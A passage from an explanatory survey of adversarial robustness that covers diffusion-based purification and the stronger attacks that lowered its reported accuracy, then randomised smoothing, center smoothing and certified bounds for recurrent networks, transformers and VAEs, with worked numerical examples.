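DiffPure was also more robust to kinds of attack that adversarial training had not covered. When the attacker warped the image instead of changing its colours, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 4.8% accuracy and DiffPure kept 55%.

In an ablation, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent one that uses no fresh noise. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that randomness makes the defence stronger. Randomness also makes a defence harder to test, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers owe their robustness mainly to noisy gradients, which keep attackers away from the most effective directions.

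### How the claimed accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid storing every denoising step for backpropagation. The method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed attack gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the attacks on the full defence. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD fell from 74.4% with adjoint gradients to 46.8%. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that steers its output towards the input picture, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. AutoAttack, the usual standard for classifiers, was weaker here and left DiffPure at 63.6%.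 They recommend PGD with gradients averaged over many random purifications.

Averaging gradients also has a drawback, because two random purifications of one picture may fail in different ways, and their gradients can then point in different directions and cancel. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives more weight to the purifications that share a weakness and largely ignores the rest.

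They also questioned what a single test of a random defence means. If a purifier lets a picture through as an error one time in ten, an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Against DiffPure, 46% of the attacked pictures succeeded on some runs and failed on others. A single trial put robust accuracy at 59.6%, while accuracy over ten submissions was 41.7%. (The paper's text attaches these two figures to the wrong quantities, since its own theorem says that the single trial overestimates.)

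DiffPure classified clean pictures correctly 91% of the time, but it got only 77% of them right on all ten runs. The ten-submission score should therefore be compared with that 77% baseline, because some of the errors it counts as vulnerability would occur without an attack.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in the gradient code of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers. Rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes, and some attacks ignored the gradient that flows through a purifier's guidance. Most also averaged over too few random draws. Once these faults were fixed and repeated submissions were allowed, the purifiers' accuracy dropped below 17.19%.

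Kassis and colleagues present a theorem that the attacker rewrites the denoiser's parameters. The weights stay fixed, but the argument does establish that a gradient taken through the whole defence finds inputs that the denoiser turns into misleading pictures. They then classified several purified copies of each input and took a vote, which helped the defence somewhat. A last attack, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, brought accuracy close to zero even against the vote. That attack limits visible change instead of the size of each pixel's change, so its result is not directly comparable with the 8/255 figures.

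| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2022: AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| 2023: PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| 2023: PGD, backpropagation through a shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| 2024: DiffHammer, one submission | 59.6% |
| 2024: DiffHammer, ten submissions | 41.7% |
| 2026: DiffBreak's smooth perturbations, no 8/255 limit | 0.0% |

The teams did not all run the defence with identical settings, which is probably why the 2024 single-submission score is above the 2023 one.

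The zero comes from *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which tested DiffPure as a baseline for a newer kind of purifier. The new purifier optimises the image itself at test time, pulling it towards a target that combines a heavily denoised version with a lightly denoised one. It kept 88.3% accuracy under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient through the purifier in a single step. Accuracy fell to 71.1% when AutoAttack was run through the full optimisation. A variant that adds a second model, trained to recognise adversarial perturbations, kept 87.5%.

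If that figure held, it would beat the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench by 12 points. The result is still uncertain because the full-gradient test covered only 128 images and the DiffBreak test only 64. The attack that used the backward-pass approximation lowered the same variant's accuracy by just 0.4 points from a clean accuracy of 92.9%, so it was hardly working. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that purifiers with an inner optimisation loop look far more robust than they are when an attack leaves out higher-order gradients.

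### Purifying sound and text

The same method works on audio if the diffusion model generates waveforms, according to the review in *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023). Wu and colleagues tested it in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) and reported robust accuracy up to 20 points higher than earlier defences. They defended a classifier of short spoken commands, so the result does not cover systems that transcribe whole sentences, where the purifier would also have to preserve every word. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions an extension to 3D point clouds.

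Words are discrete, so a purifier can't add small amounts of noise to text as it can to an image. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a defense that masks some of the words at random and uses a language model to fill them in. This can remove a synonym substituted by an attacker, but it may also replace "dull" with "good", changing the review's meaning.

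Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks, so it can't be used on most of the live streams that recurrent networks process.

### A proof by majority vote

Each purifier above had to be tested with the best attack available, and a stronger attack might still defeat it. A certified bound avoids this problem because it holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those that no known attack finds.

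The most widely used method, randomised smoothing, also begins by adding noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and return the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. They prove that no perturbation can change the result if its $\ell_2$ length is below

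$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, so $R=0.25\times2.56=0.64$.

The formula follows from a limit on how much an answer's probability can change when the noise distribution shifts. Moving the input by 0.64 shifts the distribution by 1.28 standard deviations. At worst, this lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.5 and raises one of 0.1 to 0.5, which produces a tie. A smaller move leaves the first answer ahead for any network architecture. The proof uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect the result.

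In practice, one estimates $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, this many samples can only show that $p_A$ is above about 0.9999, which limits the radius to roughly $3.8\sigma$.

The certified radii are also small. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers an attacker who changes every value by up to about 3/255, while the usual limit is 8/255. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale when spread evenly over an image's 150,000 values.

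Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so placing a denoiser in front of them helps. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. They ran one denoising step on each noisy copy of an image, classified the results and took a vote over the labels. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71%. The method uses nearly the same components as DiffPure, but the vote makes it possible to prove robustness.

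Kassis and colleagues object that such certificates need thousands of runs per input and do not cover changes that exceed the radius but remain invisible to people. Both points are correct, and the second applies to any norm-based bound.

Diffusion models can also serve as classifiers, by choosing the class label that best helps the denoiser predict the noise. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen and colleagues (2024) certified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 with this method.

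### When the outputs cannot be counted

A majority vote over noisy copies of an input works only if some answers repeat. An image generator run on 1,000 noisy copies returns 1,000 different images, so each image gets one vote. Long transcripts have nearly the same problem, because changing one comma makes a new sentence. Averaging the outputs instead would blur images and is not possible for sentences.

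Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, choose a typical output instead of the most frequent one. They need only a distance $d$ between outputs, such as a perceptual distance between images. The smoothed output $\bar f(x)$ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs on noisy copies of $x$. To certify a budget $\epsilon$, one widens the ball around $\bar f(x)$ until it holds a share $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the outputs. If its radius is then $R$, every $x'$ within the budget satisfies

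$$d\big(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\big)\le 2R.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the share is $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$. Because the clouds overlap, a ball of radius $R$ that holds 69% of the outputs for $x$ still holds at least half of the outputs for $x'$. The smallest ball that holds half the outputs for $x'$ therefore has radius at most $R$. Two balls that each hold half the outputs for $x'$ must share one (leaving aside an exact tie), and that output lies within $R$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

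Finding the exact centre is usually impossible. A program can instead pick the sampled output that has the smallest median distance to the others, which may double the radius of the second ball and so weakens the guarantee to $3R$.

The certificate weakens quickly as the budget grows. At $\epsilon=0.64$ the ball must contain 90% of the outputs, and at $\epsilon=1.5$ it must contain 99.9%, so a few outliers are enough to make the certificate useless. The choice of distance matters just as much. If 69% of a speech recogniser's transcripts lie within two words of the centre, the guarantee allows a change of four words, but dropping only two turns "do not transfer the money" into "transfer the money".

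Forecasts are easier to certify because numbers can be ordered. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang et al., 2020) takes the median output over noisy copies of the input and bounds it by percentiles. If the perturbation budget is half the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, the median forecast under attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecasts on noisy copies of the clean input. If those percentiles are 98 and 103 megawatts, no perturbation within the budget can push the median outside that range.

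For speech recognition, Olivier and Raj (2021) aligned the transcripts of noisy copies of the audio and voted word by word. Under adaptive attacks, this method withstood inaudible noise, but the alignment step invalidates the proof of robustness.

All of these methods add Gaussian noise, which suits sound, images and sensor readings but not text. *SAFER* (2020) smooths a text classifier by replacing words with random synonyms. Its certificate covers only substitutions from a fixed synonym list, not typing errors or inserted phrases.

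### Following the bounds through a recurrent network

The other way to prove robustness is to start with a range for each input number, compute the resulting range of each unit in the network in turn, and check whether the true class must still have the highest score. The certified size is the largest perturbation budget that passes this check. This method adds no random noise, so the proof applies to the original model.

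In a recurrent network, the ranges pass through the same update at every step, so any overestimate carries into the next one. For example, suppose each step rotates a state of two numbers by 45 degrees, and the first input can shift each number by at most $\epsilon$. Neither number can ever differ from its clean value by more than $1.41\epsilon$, because rotation preserves lengths. Tracking a separate range for each number discards the relationship between them, so the ranges grow by a factor of 1.41 at every step. The calculated shift reaches $32\epsilon$ after ten steps and $1{,}024\epsilon$ after twenty, and the certified size shrinks accordingly, although the network is as stable as before.

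POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) instead bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the inputs. These bounds capture how values vary together, so they would be exact in the rotation example. They lose precision only at nonlinear operations. In a plain recurrent network, each tanh curve is bounded by two straight lines, which fit closely if the input range is narrow. The ranges are wider at later steps, so the lines fit worse and the bounds still loosen as the sequence gets longer.

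An LSTM adds a second difficulty, because its gates multiply. The memory update contains $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$, and an attacker can influence both factors. A product of two varying numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface, which curves upward in one direction and downward in another, so POPQORN has to enclose it between two flat planes. Suppose the gate $f$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the memory $c$ between −1 and 1. The best pair of parallel planes comes from

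$$fc = f_m c + f c_m - f_m c_m + (f-f_m)(c-c_m),$$

where $f_m=0.5$ and $c_m=0$ are the midpoints. The first three terms are linear, and the last can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. This error is proportional to the width of both ranges, so doubling both quadruples it. In a long sequence the memory's range widens, the error grows faster than the range, and the new error widens the next range.

*Cert-RNN* (Du et al., 2021) derives exact formulas for such planes case by case and tracks the dependencies between quantities more closely. On a small recurrent network reading MNIST digits as sequences, it certified budgets that were on average 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's. The network was the same in both cases, so the gain comes only from tighter bounds. Both methods give lower bounds on the network's true limit, which lies somewhere between the largest certified budget and the smallest successful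 attack.

State-space models are easier to bound when their transition matrices are fixed. In S4 the state update is linear with fixed matrices, so the largest shift an attacker can cause in the state can be computed exactly from the matrices, for sequences of any length. Only the non-linear layers in between need approximate bounds. Mamba computes its transition factors from the input, so its state update again multiplies two quantities that the attacker controls.

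Transformers also multiply, first to compare tokens and then to weight them, but they do not repeat the operation along the sequence. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) certified radii on average 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. It also certified classifiers against an attacker who can replace every word of a long text with a synonym.

### Certified VAEs

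In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) constrain a VAE's encoder and decoder during training so that neither network's output can change faster than a chosen rate as its input changes. Because a VAE's output is random, they count it as robust if the reconstruction of the altered picture lies within a distance $r$ of the original reconstruction more often than not.

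A simplified version of the bound is short. Let the decoder's output change by at most $a$ times the change in its code, and the encoder's mean by at most $b$ times the change in its input. Let the encoder always use the same spread $s$. Two random codes, one for $x$ and one for $x+\delta$, differ by at most

$$b\,\|\delta\| + s\,\|\eta'-\eta\|,$$

and for a code of ten numbers the noise term $\|\eta'-\eta\|$ is below 4.32 half of the time. The reconstruction therefore stays within $r$ at least half of the time if

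$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{r}{a} - 4.32\,s\right).$$

With $a=b=1$, $s=0.1$ and $r=1$, the certified size is 0.57, because the VAE's own noise uses up 0.43 of the allowance. If both networks respond three times as steeply, $r/a$ falls to 0.33, which is less than the noise alone, and there is no guarantee. Ordinary training puts no limit on $a$ and $b$, so a certificate of this kind requires building those limits in from the start. The limits reduce detail in the output, because a decoder that may change only slowly has to produce similar images for nearby codes.
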